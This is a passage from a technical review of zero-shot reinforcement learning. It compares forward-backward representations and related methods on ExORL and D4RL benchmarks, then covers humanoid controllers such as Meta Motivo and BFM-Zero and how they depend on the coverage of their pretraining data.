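In simulated tests, the best zero-shot methods have averaged about 80 to 100 percent of the score of agents trained on the same kind of recorded data with the task's rewards added. They are further behind agents that practiced the task freely.

### The 2022 benchmark

In 2022, Touati and colleagues released the first systematic test. They compared forward-backward (FB) representations with ten versions of universal successor features, which differed only in how they obtained the basic features. The four environments were a maze with four rooms, a two-legged Walker, a running Cheetah and a four-legged Quadruped. Reaching 20 goals in the maze counted as one task, and each robot had four tasks, such as standing, walking, running and flipping.

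Each method learned from three reward-free datasets, named RND, APS and Proto after the exploration methods that gathered them. One of the 11 methods could use only its own dataset, which left 403 combinations of method, task and dataset. The researchers ran each combination with ten random seeds, divided each score by that of offline TD3, the agent trained on the same dataset with the task's rewards, and averaged the results over tasks and environments.

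FB reached 81 percent of this topline overall and 85 percent with the RND data. Laplacian features, which change smoothly, were the only consistent alternative and came second with 74 percent. The table shows scores for the RND data, averaged over each environment's tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Source of the features | Maze | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB, learned together with the predictions | 710 | 513 | 606 | 654 |
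| Laplacian features | 707 | 242 | 505 | 613 |
| Modeling visits over many steps | 532 | 255 | 663 | 621 |
| Modeling the next step's probabilities | 759 | 13 | 403 | 640 |
| Contrasting nearby states with random ones | 736 | 357 | 332 | 117 |
| Predicting the next state | 8 | 267 | 702 | 527 |
| Predicting the next latent state | 8 | 289 | 610 | 76 |
| Recovering the action between two states | 4 | 350 | 198 | 511 |
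| Compressing and reconstructing the state | 4 | 277 | 536 | 422 |
| An untrained random network | 9 | 230 | 685 | 258 |

Methods that predict or reconstruct states failed completely in the maze. The state there already contains the agent's coordinates, so these methods had little to learn beyond them, and coordinates alone are poor features for reaching goals.

Modeling the next step's probabilities worked in the maze and failed on Cheetah. Touati and colleagues suggest this is because a physical body barely moves in one step, so the next state looks almost the same as the current one, and a short list of numbers captures little of the difference. Differences become clearer over many steps, which is the span FB models.

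Contrastive features are learned from pairs of states sampled from the same recording, and this sampling can be very noisy. The method in the third row learns a closely related quantity with temporal-difference updates, and it scored 621 on Walker, compared with 117 for contrastive features. The eleventh method, APS, learns features that make its policies easy to tell apart. It averaged 71 on Walker with its own data, while FB scored 600 when trained on the same data.

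Random features beat FB on Quadruped, so success on those four tasks is weak evidence that the features are good. The researchers also tuned the settings by hand on Walker with the RND data and reused them for all methods, which may inflate the Walker column relative to the others. All the environments were deterministic, and results could differ where the same action can have different outcomes.

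### What the percentage leaves out

A low topline can make a weak agent look better than it is, as happened on Quadruped with the Proto data. FB averaged only 222 there, against 690 with the APS data. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that the low topline inflated the ranking of the features that predict the next state.

The topline isn't a strict upper limit either, since another algorithm might get more out of the same data. Jeen therefore used two toplines. Offline TD3 has the best overall single-task results on these datasets, so it indicates how well an agent can do with them. CQL, which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, works more like Jeen's zero-shot agents, so it better indicates how much performance they lose by preparing for every task.

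On the benchmark's 12 robot tasks, the 2022 FB agent achieved at most 74 percent of the score possible with free practice. It averaged 591 with the RND data, while an improved FB agent in the later paper *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* averaged 804. The improved agent learned from recordings of TD3 agents practicing online, which had practiced 11 of the 12 tasks. The 2022 agent's percentage would be lower if agents trained online can score above 804.

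### Three sources of error

A zero-shot agent can lose performance when it represents the reward, when it learns its policies, and when it infers the task vector. Let J be a policy's return under the true reward r, and let r̂ be the closest reward that the agent's features can express. π*ᵣ and π*ᵣ̂ are the best possible policies for these two rewards. The agent has its own policy for r̂, π_z, but may estimate the task vector wrongly and follow π_ẑ instead. The total loss is then

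J(π*ᵣ) − J(π_ẑ) = [J(π*ᵣ) − J(π*ᵣ̂)] + [J(π*ᵣ̂) − J(π_z)] + [J(π_z) − J(π_ẑ)]

The brackets measure the loss from representing the reward, from imperfect learning and from inferring the task, in that order. If the four policies scored 900, 870, 700 and 680, the losses would be 30, 170 and 20, and better learning would help most. (Di Ventura and colleagues use "inference error" more broadly, to include what an inexact factorization loses.)

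The three losses interact. Errors in learning can distort the family of policies so that the policy with index z is no longer the best one for r̂. An agent can then do better by choosing a different z, even if it estimated the original one perfectly.

### Imperfect learning

Plain FB often overestimates actions that are missing from its data. Its policy network then learns to choose those actions, because nothing in the data contradicts the estimate. Advantage weighting, a standard remedy in single-task learning, trains the policy to imitate recorded actions instead, and gives more weight to those that look better than average for the task vector z:

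weight ∝ exp(A(s, a, z) / β), where A(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z) · z − E[F(s, a′, z) · z]

The expectation is over the actions a′ that the current policy would take, and a smaller β concentrates the weight on the best recorded actions. On data recorded from TD3 agents, this version, FB-AW, raised the average score on the practiced tasks from 607 to 849 for Walker and from 433 to 809 for Quadruped. For a simulated humanoid, it raised scores from near zero to usable levels. But on the RND data, which contain no purposeful behavior, it lowered Walker's average from 682 to 542.

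The closest comparison with task-trained agents used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained online gets 100. Over nine locomotion datasets, plain FB totaled 201.3 (the published total of 22.3 is the average), FB-AW 696.2, and FB-AWARE, which adds a more flexible task vector, 719.5. Two strong single-task algorithms, IQL and XQL, totaled 692.6 and 752.9. FB-AWARE's average score per dataset was 80, compared with 77 for IQL and 84 for XQL.

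The totals don't show how results varied by environment. FB-AWARE beat XQL on the cheetah and walker datasets but reached only 74 percent of XQL's score on the one-legged hopper and 78 percent on two datasets from a simulated kitchen.

These tests also favored the zero-shot agent. Most D4RL recordings come from agents attempting the same task that the test uses, so the data already point toward the right behavior. Copying the recorded actions without any reward earned 466.7. The researchers also tuned the FB settings separately for each environment, as is usual for single-task agents, but a customer with a new reward would have no scores to tune against.

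Another learning problem comes from the made-up tasks in pretraining. Most methods draw some or all of their task vectors at random, although a robot's body allows only certain behaviors. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* shows that for a random z of length 1, the expected variance of returns across policies is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

Each λ measures how much the achievable behaviors vary along one direction of the feature space. If they vary along only ten directions, with λ = 1 for each, the variance is 0.2 for a z of 50 numbers and 0.01 for a z of 1,000. When good and bad policies differ this little, noise can overwhelm the training signal.

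The proposed remedy takes task vectors from the data. It cuts random stretches from the recordings, adds up the discounted features of each and rescales the sum to length 1. The result is the task vector z under which that stretch earns the most reward. Training then samples from a distribution fitted to these vectors. With the RND data for Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, this improved scores by 20 percent on average and gave higher scores in 13 of 15 comparisons. When z had 750 or 1,000 numbers, methods trained on random tasks almost failed on Cheetah and Walker, while those trained on the new tasks stayed fairly stable.

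This makes longer task vectors more practical, but the gain may not extend to unusual requests. Both the training tasks and the benchmark's test tasks resemble recorded behavior, whereas a customer might want something the robot can do but rarely did in the data.

*TD-JEPA* (2025), which introduces a method that learns features by predicting future latent states, proves that a small training loss limits the error in the agent's predicted returns. For any reward whose squared values add up to at most 1, the squared prediction error, summed over states and averaged over the agent's policies, is at most twice the loss. The bound doesn't guarantee that any of these policies is good.

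### Representing the reward

Ordinary FB compares every reward with the same fixed set of features. FB-AWARE lets later features depend on what the earlier ones found. It computes the task vector in blocks:

z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)], then z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)], and so on

If the first block shows that the rewards concern temperatures near freezing, the second block can use its numbers to separate 0 degrees from 1. For a reward about comfortable rooms, the same numbers could separate 19 degrees from 20. In principle, two blocks can represent any continuous conversion from rewards to task vectors, which a fixed set of features cannot do. But training is noisier and takes longer.

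The gain was clearest on a simulated robot arm that had to reach exact positions. With a z of 128 numbers, plain FB scored 33, FB-AW 72 and FB-AWARE 83. Even 83 is low, because the arm earns about 1 for each step it spends near the target in a 250-step episode. On robot tasks that the recorded agents had not practiced, the new features added 3 percent for Cheetah, 9 percent for Walker and 17 percent for Quadruped, but nothing for the humanoid. They made little difference on tasks the agents had practiced.

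The researchers conclude that the range of rewards the agent can express was probably not the main limit in these environments. That may not hold for other tasks, because most of the tests reward speed, height or posture, which even a short task vector can capture fairly well. A test with a rare but costly event, such as frozen pipes in the heating example, could have a different result.

Other ways of learning features have also caught up with FB. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compares them using a z of 512 numbers. Its own method predicts the next latent state under an added constraint. When Cheetah had to walk backward, this method scored 822, proto successor measures 818, FB 630 and random features 273. When it had to run forward, proto successor measures scored 451, FB 381, the paper's method 334 and random features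 75.

### Inferring the task

The FB formula averages r(s)B(s) over the data, so the most common states dominate the result. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) illustrates this with a ring-shaped environment in which most of the data lie near the inner edge. When the rewards formed a square, two circles or a cross, the formula produced a blurred version of each shape. The same pretrained model could represent the shapes much more sharply with a better z.

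Their method, ZOL, searches for that z without further practice. It uses the FB networks to estimate how much more often policy z would visit a state than the data do:

w_z(s) = (1 − γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)] · B(s)

Here s₀ is a starting state and a₀ is the action the policy takes there. If a policy would spend 6 percent of its discounted time in states that make up 2 percent of the data, those states get a weight of 3. The weighted average of the recorded rewards estimates the policy's return. ZOL starts from the usual z and adjusts it step by step to raise this estimate, with penalties for extreme state weights and for moving far from the original z. The network weights don't change, but each new task needs its own optimization, so the selection isn't strictly instant.

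On 16 tasks with the RND data, ZOL averaged 627.2 and plain FB 592.5, a gain of 6 percent. Asadulaev and colleagues report 10 percent because they average the gains of the individual tasks, which gives more weight to tasks with low scores, such as running with Cheetah, where the score rose from 125 to 190. On OGBench, a harder set of long mazes and object-moving tasks, ZOL's average success rate was 47 percent and FB's was 45 percent, a difference within the noise. Both methods almost always failed to arrange two cubes.

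Inference errors could still be large despite ZOL's modest gains, because its estimates come from the same imperfect networks. Sikchi and colleagues found larger improvements by letting the agent practice briefly while it searched for a better z.

### Which results can be compared

Only rows with the same data and the same comparison belong together in this table. For D4RL, the percentages divide total scores by XQL's.

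| Method | Topline | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB (2022) | Offline TD3 | RND, APS and Proto, 13 tasks | 81% of topline |
| Laplacian features (2022) | Offline TD3 | RND, APS and Proto, 13 tasks | 74% of topline |
| FB (2022) | Offline TD3 | RND only, 13 tasks | 85% of topline |
| Plain FB | XQL | D4RL locomotion, 9 datasets | 27% of topline |
| FB-AW | XQL | D4RL locomotion, 9 datasets | 92% of topline |
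| FB-AWARE | XQL | D4RL locomotion, 9 datasets | 96% of topline |
| FB-AWARE | XQL | D4RL kitchen, 2 datasets | 78% of topline |
| Task vectors taken from the data | None (compared with random task vectors) | RND, 3 robots | 20% higher on average |
| Plain FB (2026 test) | None | RND, 16 tasks | 592.5 |
| TD-JEPA (2026 test) | None | RND, 16 tasks | 553.2 |
| ZOL (2026 test) | None | RND, 16 tasks | 627.2 |

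The 81 and 96 percent figures don't show that the field closed most of the gap in two years, because the first comes from exploratory data and the second mostly from recordings of the tested task. Averages can also mislead within a single test. TD-JEPA has the lowest score of the last three rows because it did badly in the maze, but on the 12 robot tasks alone it averaged 619, ahead of ZOL with 605 and FB with 570.

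Scores from different papers are even harder to compare, even for the same method and data. On the task of making Cheetah run forward, plain FB trained on the RND data scored 247 in the 2022 benchmark, 307 in the paper that introduced FB-AWARE, and 125 in the tests by Asadulaev and colleagues. These differences are larger than most improvements reported for new methods. The papers used different settings, and the number of labeled states used to compute z ranged from 5,120 to 100,000.

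Researchers also choose their final scores differently. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates agents every 10,000 training steps and reports the highest score for each environment, which tends to favor lucky evaluations. According to *SUAF* (2026), Zheng and colleagues instead average the last three evaluations when testing one-step FB. *SUAF* also found that the published settings for one-step FB don't match the released code, which uses a different network for B.

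The 2026 test of ZOL gives no score for an agent trained on each task. If its FB agent reached 85 percent of offline TD3's score, as FB did in 2022, ZOL's 6 percent gain over FB would bring it to about 90 percent. But FB's scores vary so much between papers that this is only a rough guess.

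## What can one pretrained controller make a humanoid do?

A humanoid is a harder test of retargeting than the robots in the earlier benchmarks, because it falls over unless the controller keeps correcting its balance. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) introduces Meta Motivo, a pretrained controller for a simulated human body. It is a behavior foundation model (BFM), meaning a controller that is pretrained on many behaviors and then takes a reward, a target pose or a recorded motion as a prompt. Thirty times a second, Meta Motivo reads 358 numbers describing the body's pose and motion and sets 69 numbers that steer the joints.

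Plain forward-backward (FB) training works poorly on a humanoid. A humanoid that explores at random spends most of its time on the floor, so its data contain little walking or sitting. With a task vector z of limited length, FB also has little to guide it toward the policies people would find useful. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that FB then tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks of interest. They addressed this by adding recordings of people.

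### Keeping the policies close to human motion

The recordings come from AMASS, a public collection of motion-capture data. The researchers removed motions that involve objects, such as stepping onto a box, and kept 8,902 motions (about 29 hours) for training and 990 (about 3 hours) for testing. The recordings contain body positions and rotations but not the muscle forces or motor commands behind them, so the controller cannot copy recorded actions.

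Meta Motivo learns F and B with the usual FB loss while it practices in a simulator without task rewards. Training also includes a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recorded human motion from the controller's own. The recordings enter training in four steps:

1. The system converts each short stretch of a recording into a task vector by averaging B over its states, as in the imitation method of Pirotta and colleagues.
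2. The discriminator D(s, z) receives a state and a task vector and estimates the probability that the pair came from a recording.
3. A second value network, Q, learns how much "human-likeness" reward a policy will collect, where the reward at each step is log(D / (1 − D)).
4. The policy learns to maximize F(s, a, z) · z + αQ(s, a, z), where α sets how strongly human motion constrains it.

If a pair of state and task vector is three times as common in the recordings as in the controller's behavior, a perfect discriminator outputs 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the pair is three times as common in the controller's behavior, the output is 0.25 and the reward is about −1.1. The policy therefore earns more reward by moving toward states that people visit more often than the controller does.

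The discriminator needs z because a movement can be natural but wrong for the task. Without z, it would accept a perfect walking pose from a policy whose task vector came from a recording of somebody sitting down. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed z from the discriminator, the controller did about as well on rewards but was worse at reproducing motions.

A version that trained the policy on the human-likeness term alone, without F · z, scored lower on both rewards and motions. Sixty percent of the task vectors used in training come from recordings, 20 percent from states that the controller has reached, and 20 percent from random directions. The random directions ensure that some of the training covers requests unlike anything in the recordings.

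Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested whether the controller has to act during training or can learn from recorded data alone. They saved all 30 million transitions that Meta Motivo had collected and trained a second controller on them offline, using advantage weighting, the remedy for overestimated actions that had helped FB on other recorded data. The offline controller did substantially worse with the same number of learning updates. A controller that acts during training can try an action whose value it overestimates, fall over and correct the estimate.

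### The test against retrained agents

The test had three parts. In the first, the controller received 45 reward functions for tasks such as walking sideways, crawling, spinning and raising one arm. Each reward was between 0 and 1 per step, and each episode lasted 300 steps (10 seconds). In the second, the controller had to reach 50 poses, starting from a recorded state or a random fall. In the third, it had to reproduce the 990 held-out motions.

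The toplines came from agents that each practiced freely on a single task. For rewards and poses, a TD3 agent was trained from scratch on each one, and the best of five runs became the topline. For motions, two specialized imitation methods were trained separately on each recording, and the topline for each measure was the better of the two results. These toplines are harder to match than the offline TD3 agents in the 2022 benchmark.

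The table gives Meta Motivo's scores as percentages of the toplines. The larger model uses a deeper network with 288 million parameters, compared with 25 million for the standard model.

| Test | Standard model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards collected | 61% | 72% |
| Poses: time spent at or near the target | 69% | 84% |
| Poses: share reached | 48% | 67% |
| Held-out motions: similarity to the recording | 80% | 96% |
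| Held-out motions: share followed closely throughout | 88% | 89% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report an overall score of 73.4 percent for the standard model. That is the average of seven percentages, the five in the table and two more for motions seen in training, and four of the seven measure imitation. If rewards, poses and motions counted equally, the average would be about 68 percent. The larger model would score about 85 percent by the first method and 80 percent by the second.

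For a customer who wants to give the robot new rewards, the first row matters most, and its average hides large differences between tasks.

| Reward tasks | Number | Standard model, share of TD3's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% |
| Walking and running | 8 | 87% |
| Sitting, lying, crouching and splits | 6 | 71% |
| Moving with a lowered body | 4 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% |
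| Spinning | 6 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% |

The controller does well on movements that are common in the motion-capture recordings, which contain far more walking than handstands. It does worse when the reward requires precision. It matched TD3 with both wrists low, as in ordinary standing, but scored 33 percent when both wrists had to be between 1.4 and 1.6 meters high. Those results varied so much between training runs that the standard deviation exceeded the average. In one crawling position, it earned 90 percent of TD3's score for staying still and 8 percent for moving forward at speed.

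The standard model was similarly weak at poses on the floor. It reached none of the sitting and lying poses, while TD3 reached all of them. Yet it earned about 70 percent of TD3's score on the rewards for sitting and lying on the ground. It can get down on the floor, but it can't match a specific pose there.

### How the reward reaches the controller

Most of the 45 rewards include a penalty for strong motor commands, which discourages jerky movement. Meta Motivo cannot use this penalty because B takes only the state as input, so the task vector cannot include a penalty on actions. Tirinzoni and colleagues instead rely on the human-likeness term to prevent violent movements. That term has roughly the same effect here, but a user could not penalize strong motor commands to make the robot save its battery.

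The researchers also changed the formula for z. The standard one averages r(s)B(s), and they used

z ∝ E[exp(10 r(s)) · r(s) · B(s)]

over 100,000 stored states. This worked better, probably because the controller's experience was so varied. Under the standard formula, a state with a reward of 1 counts twice as much as a state with a reward of 0.5. Under the new one, it counts about 300 times as much. The controller therefore aims for states that satisfy the request completely and almost ignores partial successes. That suits a reward for standing on one's hands. It could distort a reward that balances two aims, such as speed against a steady posture, where the best behavior may score 0.6 at every step.

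### Planning with a perfect simulator

A planner can use the full reward, including the penalty on strong commands. Tirinzoni and colleagues gave MPPI, the sampling method described earlier, the real simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions contained no errors. At every step, MPPI tried 256 plans of 32 steps each and refined them ten times. It averaged 178.5 on the rewards, compared with 151.7 for the standard Meta Motivo and 249.7 for TD3.

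The planner needed at least 30 minutes for each 10-second episode. Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds, of which 7 went into labeling states with the reward, 3 into computing z and 2 into running the policy. The first two steps happen only once per reward, so the controller can then keep pursuing the same reward faster than real time. Tirinzoni and colleagues caution that the timings depend on implementation details, but a gap this large would remain after a good deal of optimization. The larger Meta Motivo averaged 179.9, enough to catch up with the planner.

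The planner did well on tasks where looking a second ahead is enough. It matched TD3 at walking, even with a lowered body, and scored 85 percent at spinning. It scored only 36 percent on raising the arms. It scored 1 percent on the handstand, probably because a body has to pass through many unrewarded positions before it is upside down. On poses, it reached more targets than the standard Meta Motivo but stayed near them for less time. Tirinzoni and colleagues think it didn't stay as long because its objective measured position and ignored velocity, so the body reached the pose and kept moving.

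With a learned world model instead of a perfect simulator, MPPI planning earned 3 percent of TD3's score on nine standing and walking tasks. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar actions and accumulating prediction errors. Diffuser avoids unfamiliar plans by generating whole sequences of states and actions similar to recorded ones. It averaged 85.3 across all 45 rewards and took about five hours per episode.

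### What human judges saw

Fifty people compared clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 on the same tasks. On reward tasks, they judged the two successful about equally often, although TD3 had scored much higher. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 percent of cases and TD3 in 4 percent. On pose tasks, TD3 succeeded more often, but the judges still found Meta Motivo more human-like in 69 percent of cases.

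So some of the reward gap may not matter to a person watching. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify what the arms should do, and TD3 can flail them if that helps it hold the exact target speed. Tirinzoni and colleagues argue that the recordings fill in what such a reward leaves out. However, the judges rated naturalness, and a warehouse owner might care more about speed. The researchers noticed that TD3 tended to reach poses faster at the expense of quality.

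The preference for human motion is also an objective that the user did not choose or write into the reward. It entered the policy's weights during pretraining, and no task vector can remove it. It seems benign here because it makes movements gentler and more predictable.

### Moving to a real robot

In simulation, the physics is exact and the controller knows the body's full state. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted Meta Motivo's training method for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The policy still trains entirely in simulation. The human motion data comes from LAFAN1, a set of 40 recordings, each several minutes long, which were fitted to the robot's proportions.

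They made four main changes. The first was to the networks' inputs. The robot's sensors give 64 numbers, covering its joint angles and speeds, its rotation rate and the direction of gravity, but not its height above the floor or how fast it is traveling. The policy therefore uses current readings and a short history of past readings and actions, while the networks that evaluate it during training also receive the full simulated state. The history can reveal things that a single reading cannot, such as a foot sliding farther than expected.

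The second change is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics so that the policy doesn't depend on exact values. Li and colleagues varied the friction, the center of mass and the masses of the robot's parts, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robot at random. The third change is a penalty on behavior that could damage the hardware or that the simulator models badly, such as approaching a joint's limit, changing commands abruptly or letting a foot slip. Finally, they ran 1,024 simulated robots in parallel, with many learning updates per step, to keep training stable at this scale.

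The policy now maximizes the sum of three values:

F · z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

Q_D measures human-likeness, Q_R contains the hardware penalties, and the two λ set their weights. Only the first term depends on the user's request. Removing the penalties barely changed the scores in simulation and improved them in some tests. But a controller trained without the penalties was highly unstable on the real robot, so a developer relying on simulated scores alone would have chosen the wrong one.

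### BFM-Zero's scores in simulation

To measure how much these changes reduced performance, Li and colleagues trained an idealized version in which every network saw the full state and the physics never varied. In simulation, on 24 rewards with a maximum of 500 points per episode, the idealized version averaged 299.3 and the deployable one 221.9, which is 25.86 percent lower. The deployable version did 10.65 percent worse on poses and 2.47 percent worse on motions.

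These figures don't show how far the controller falls short of agents trained separately for each reward, because the idealized version is itself a zero-shot controller and Li and colleagues did not train such agents for the 24 rewards. Multiplying their loss by Meta Motivo's 61 or 72 percent would not give that gap either, because the bodies, recordings and rewards all differ.

Performance may have dropped most on reward tasks because many rewards are given only in a narrow range of states, so small errors lower the score sharply. Li and colleagues also suspect that the way they calculated z contributed. They computed it from states that the controller had visited under randomized physics, and each random sample of states gave a slightly different z. The resulting policies performed fairly consistently on a slow walk, but a few did very badly at standing still. A user could guard against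 this by computing several z vectors and testing them in simulation before choosing one.

The choice of states to label also affects performance. Task vectors computed from LAFAN1 produced better policies for walking in various directions, which the recordings cover. States from the controller's own practice gave better results for turning, crouching and moving with a low body. Users can't determine from the reward function which set to label.

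Lengthening z from 32 to 512 numbers raised the average reward score from 213.8 to 307.4, but the score fell to 252.4 with 1,024 numbers. The drop seems to come from how z was chosen and not from the policies, since a short search for a better z brought the 1,024-number version up to or above the level of the others on the tasks where it had struggled. These scores are not comparable with the 221.9 above because they used LAFAN1 states to compute z.

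### BFM-Zero on the real robot

On the physical G1, a single model followed recordings of walking, dancing, fighting and sports, including motions extracted from ordinary video. It moved between random poses from the recordings, and when a pose was physically impossible, it settled into a similar, natural one. It also responded to rewards for walking at a set speed, turning, raising its wrists, sitting and crouching. Rewards could be added together, so combining one for walking backward with one for raising the arms made the robot do both.

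Li and colleagues present nearly all of these results qualitatively, with pictures of selected tasks, and give no success rates for rewards or poses on the real robot. For six motions, however, they measured the difference between the robot's joint angles and the recording. The average error, combined across all 29 joints, was 1.14 on the robot and 0.80 in randomized simulation, which correspond to typical errors of about 12 and 9 degrees per joint. Part of the gap may arise because the robot started from a random pose.

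One reward could also produce several behaviors. For a reward that specified the height of the wrists, different samples of states led to different task vectors, and the robot met that target in visibly different ways. This gives a user options, but the same reward doesn't guarantee the same movement.

In the most striking demonstrations, the robot recovered from disturbances without any change to its task vector. Given the vector for a T-pose, in which the arms stretch out sideways, it absorbed a hard shove by taking several quick steps, then slowed down and opened its arms again. After somebody pulled it to the floor, it stood up and returned to the pose. The vector selects a policy that covers every state, including lying on the floor, whereas a recording of a T-pose contains no instructions for getting up.

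### Controllers that follow motions and commands

Most general-purpose humanoid controllers are trained to track recorded motion. The controller takes the next frame of a recording as its goal input, and its training reward measures how closely the body matches that frame. It can follow a new recording without retraining, so it counts as retargetable for motion-tracking goals.

Tracking controllers can follow motions as well as Meta Motivo does. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained one, PHC, on all the recordings, and it followed 83 percent of the held-out motions, the same share as Meta Motivo. But it reached only 5 percent of the target poses, because it had learned to match a frame one step away and a static pose may be seconds away. A goal-conditioned version of TD3 followed 91 percent of the motions and reached 44 percent of the poses, compared with 48 percent for Meta Motivo. Neither PHC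 nor the TD3 controller can take a reward function.

Li and colleagues compared BFM-Zero with GMT, a leading tracking controller. On motions from AMASS, which BFM-Zero had not trained on, BFM-Zero's error was 1.03 and GMT's was 1.91. The researchers counted GMT's errors only until it failed. They tested its published version without retraining it on LAFAN1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. GMT's inability to get up from the floor is clearer evidence of a practical difference.

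Masked-command controllers accept a wider range of inputs. In *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) treat a velocity command, a signal from a virtual-reality headset and a recorded motion as different ways of specifying the same behavior. They first train an agent in simulation to imitate recorded motions, with access to the full simulated state. They then train a second network to reproduce that agent's actions from the information available on a real robot.

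The second network takes three groups of targets as input: the position, orientation and speed of the body's root, the positions of individual body parts, and the joint angles. During training, a random mask switches each target value on or off with a probability of one half, after a short initial phase in which more values stay on. The controller learns to fill in whatever the targets leave unspecified. To make the robot walk forward, a user can supply only a forward speed, only the path of the feet, or a complete motion. Zeng and colleagues show a real humanoid sitting down on the ground, standing up again and doing a butterfly kick. They place this controller in the same line of work as two earlier systems, HOVER, which favors a fixed set of control modes, and MaskedMimic, which controls simplified virtual characters.

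They also call their controller a behavior foundation model, the term both Tirinzoni and colleagues and Li and colleagues use for controllers that accept rewards. Buyers therefore have to ask which prompts a model accepts.

| Controller | Prompts without retraining | How the evidence was gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Motivo | Rewards, poses, motions | Simulation, against agents retrained for each task |
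| BFM-Zero | Rewards, poses, motions | Simulation scores; mostly qualitative tests on a real robot |
| PHC and GMT | Motions | Simulation |
| Masked-command controller (Zeng and colleagues) | Motions, poses, speeds and partial combinations of them | Simulation and a real robot |

A command specifies what the body should do, while a reward can let the controller choose. For example, "raise either hand above your head, whichever is easier" is simple to write as a reward that is 1 if at least one wrist is high enough and 0 otherwise. With a masked controller, someone has to choose the hand first. The same applies to trade-offs, such as walking fast but slowing down before the posture becomes unsteady. Another program could turn the reward into a motion or a command, but it would then have to do the optimization.

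Many of the rewards in these tests only specify a speed, a direction or a height, and a masked controller can take those numbers directly as commands. An overseer who sees a commanded forward speed of 0.7 meters per second also knows what the robot has been told to do. For ordinary walking and posing, a command interface may keep the goal more visible than a reward that the system has converted into z.

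### What these controllers cannot do

Meta Motivo's state describes only the humanoid's body, so a reward can't depend on a cup, a doorway or another person. A reward can make the humanoid walk at a given speed or raise a hand to shoulder height, but not walk to the kitchen or put its hand on a shelf. BFM-Zero's sensors have the same limitation. Tirinzoni and colleagues expect that adding perception would allow harder tasks, but think these might also need planning or quick adaptation at the time of use.

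Until then, a household or factory robot would need a second system that sees the room and keeps sending new task vectors or commands to the controller. The controller would handle balance and movement, and anyone checking the robot's goal would have to look at the second system.

Both reward-based controllers also depend heavily on their recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo struggles with motions and rewards on the ground, and sometimes falls or stands up unnaturally. More recordings and larger networks help, but motion capture is expensive, so they suggest learning from videos of people instead. Li and colleagues found that BFM-Zero did worse on rewards when they replaced LAFAN1 with part of AMASS, even though the AMASS portion was more than twice as long. They conclude that the range of behaviors depends on the motions used in training, but they don't yet know how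 it grows with the amount of data or model size.

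## How much depends on the data gathered before the reward is known?

Agents that learn without human recordings depend heavily on their data, as BFM-Zero does. The important property is coverage, the share of the environment's relevant states and actions that the pretraining data contain.

### Why an algorithm cannot fill the gaps

Suppose a company records a heating controller that never fires the boiler at night. Two houses could produce identical recordings even if firing at night would warm the bedrooms in one house but only waste gas in the other because of its boiler's night setting. Any algorithm that learns only from the recordings will produce the same policy for both houses. If the owners ask for warm rooms at five in the morning, that policy will be wrong in one of them. A larger network or a longer task vector z would not help, because nothing in the recordings distinguishes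 the houses.

An agent trained for one task needs data from around the good ways of doing that task, while a retargetable agent needs data from around the best behavior for every reward it may receive. No single recording has to show a whole behavior, but every part of it has to appear somewhere in the data. For example, an agent can learn to go from the hall to the garden if one recording shows a trip from the hall to the kitchen and another shows a trip from the kitchen to the garden.

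ExORL, a benchmark that Yarats and colleagues released in 2022, lets researchers keep the learning algorithm fixed and change only the data. It contains recordings of the same simulated robots from several exploration algorithms, none of which received task rewards. For example, RND rewards a robot for reaching unfamiliar states, while DIAYN trains a set of behaviors that are easy to tell apart. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports these scores for plain forward-backward (FB) agents, trained on each full dataset and on a random sample of 100,000 transitions from it:

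| Source of the data | Walker, full | Walker, sample | Quadruped, full | Quadruped, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 661 | 264 | 671 | 176 |
| APS | 517 | 370 | 668 | 340 |
| Proto | 650 | 415 | 222 | 198 |
| DIAYN | 338 | 202 | 562 | 295 |

With the full datasets, the choice of data changes the score by a factor of two for Walker and three for Quadruped. A dataset that works well for one robot can work badly for another, as Proto's did. RND scored best on both robots with the full data but worst on Quadruped with the small sample. Perhaps RND spreads its transitions over so many states that a small sample contains too few from each region, although scores on the samples also varied a lot between training runs.

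In the 2022 benchmark, offline TD3 also did badly on Quadruped with the Proto data, even though it received each task's rewards. The recordings probably lack something these tasks require, so knowing the reward in advance doesn't help much.

### Overestimated actions

Gaps in the data do more harm because plain FB tends to overestimate the value of missing actions and then choose them. The errors also spread to recorded actions, because each FB update uses a prediction for the next state that assumes the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value there.

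Suppose that in every state the network rates some unrecorded action 0.1 above the recorded ones, although it is no better. An update for a recorded action then picks up this 0.1, plus whatever error the estimates for the next state already contain. With γ = 0.95, the error grows until

error = 0.95 × (error + 0.1)

which gives 1.9, or 19 times the original mistake.

Single-task agents also have this problem, but only for one policy. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) show that FB overestimates the value of actions missing from the data across its whole family of policies. Each z favors different actions, so each can overestimate different ones. Because all the policies share the network F, an error for one z can also distort the others.

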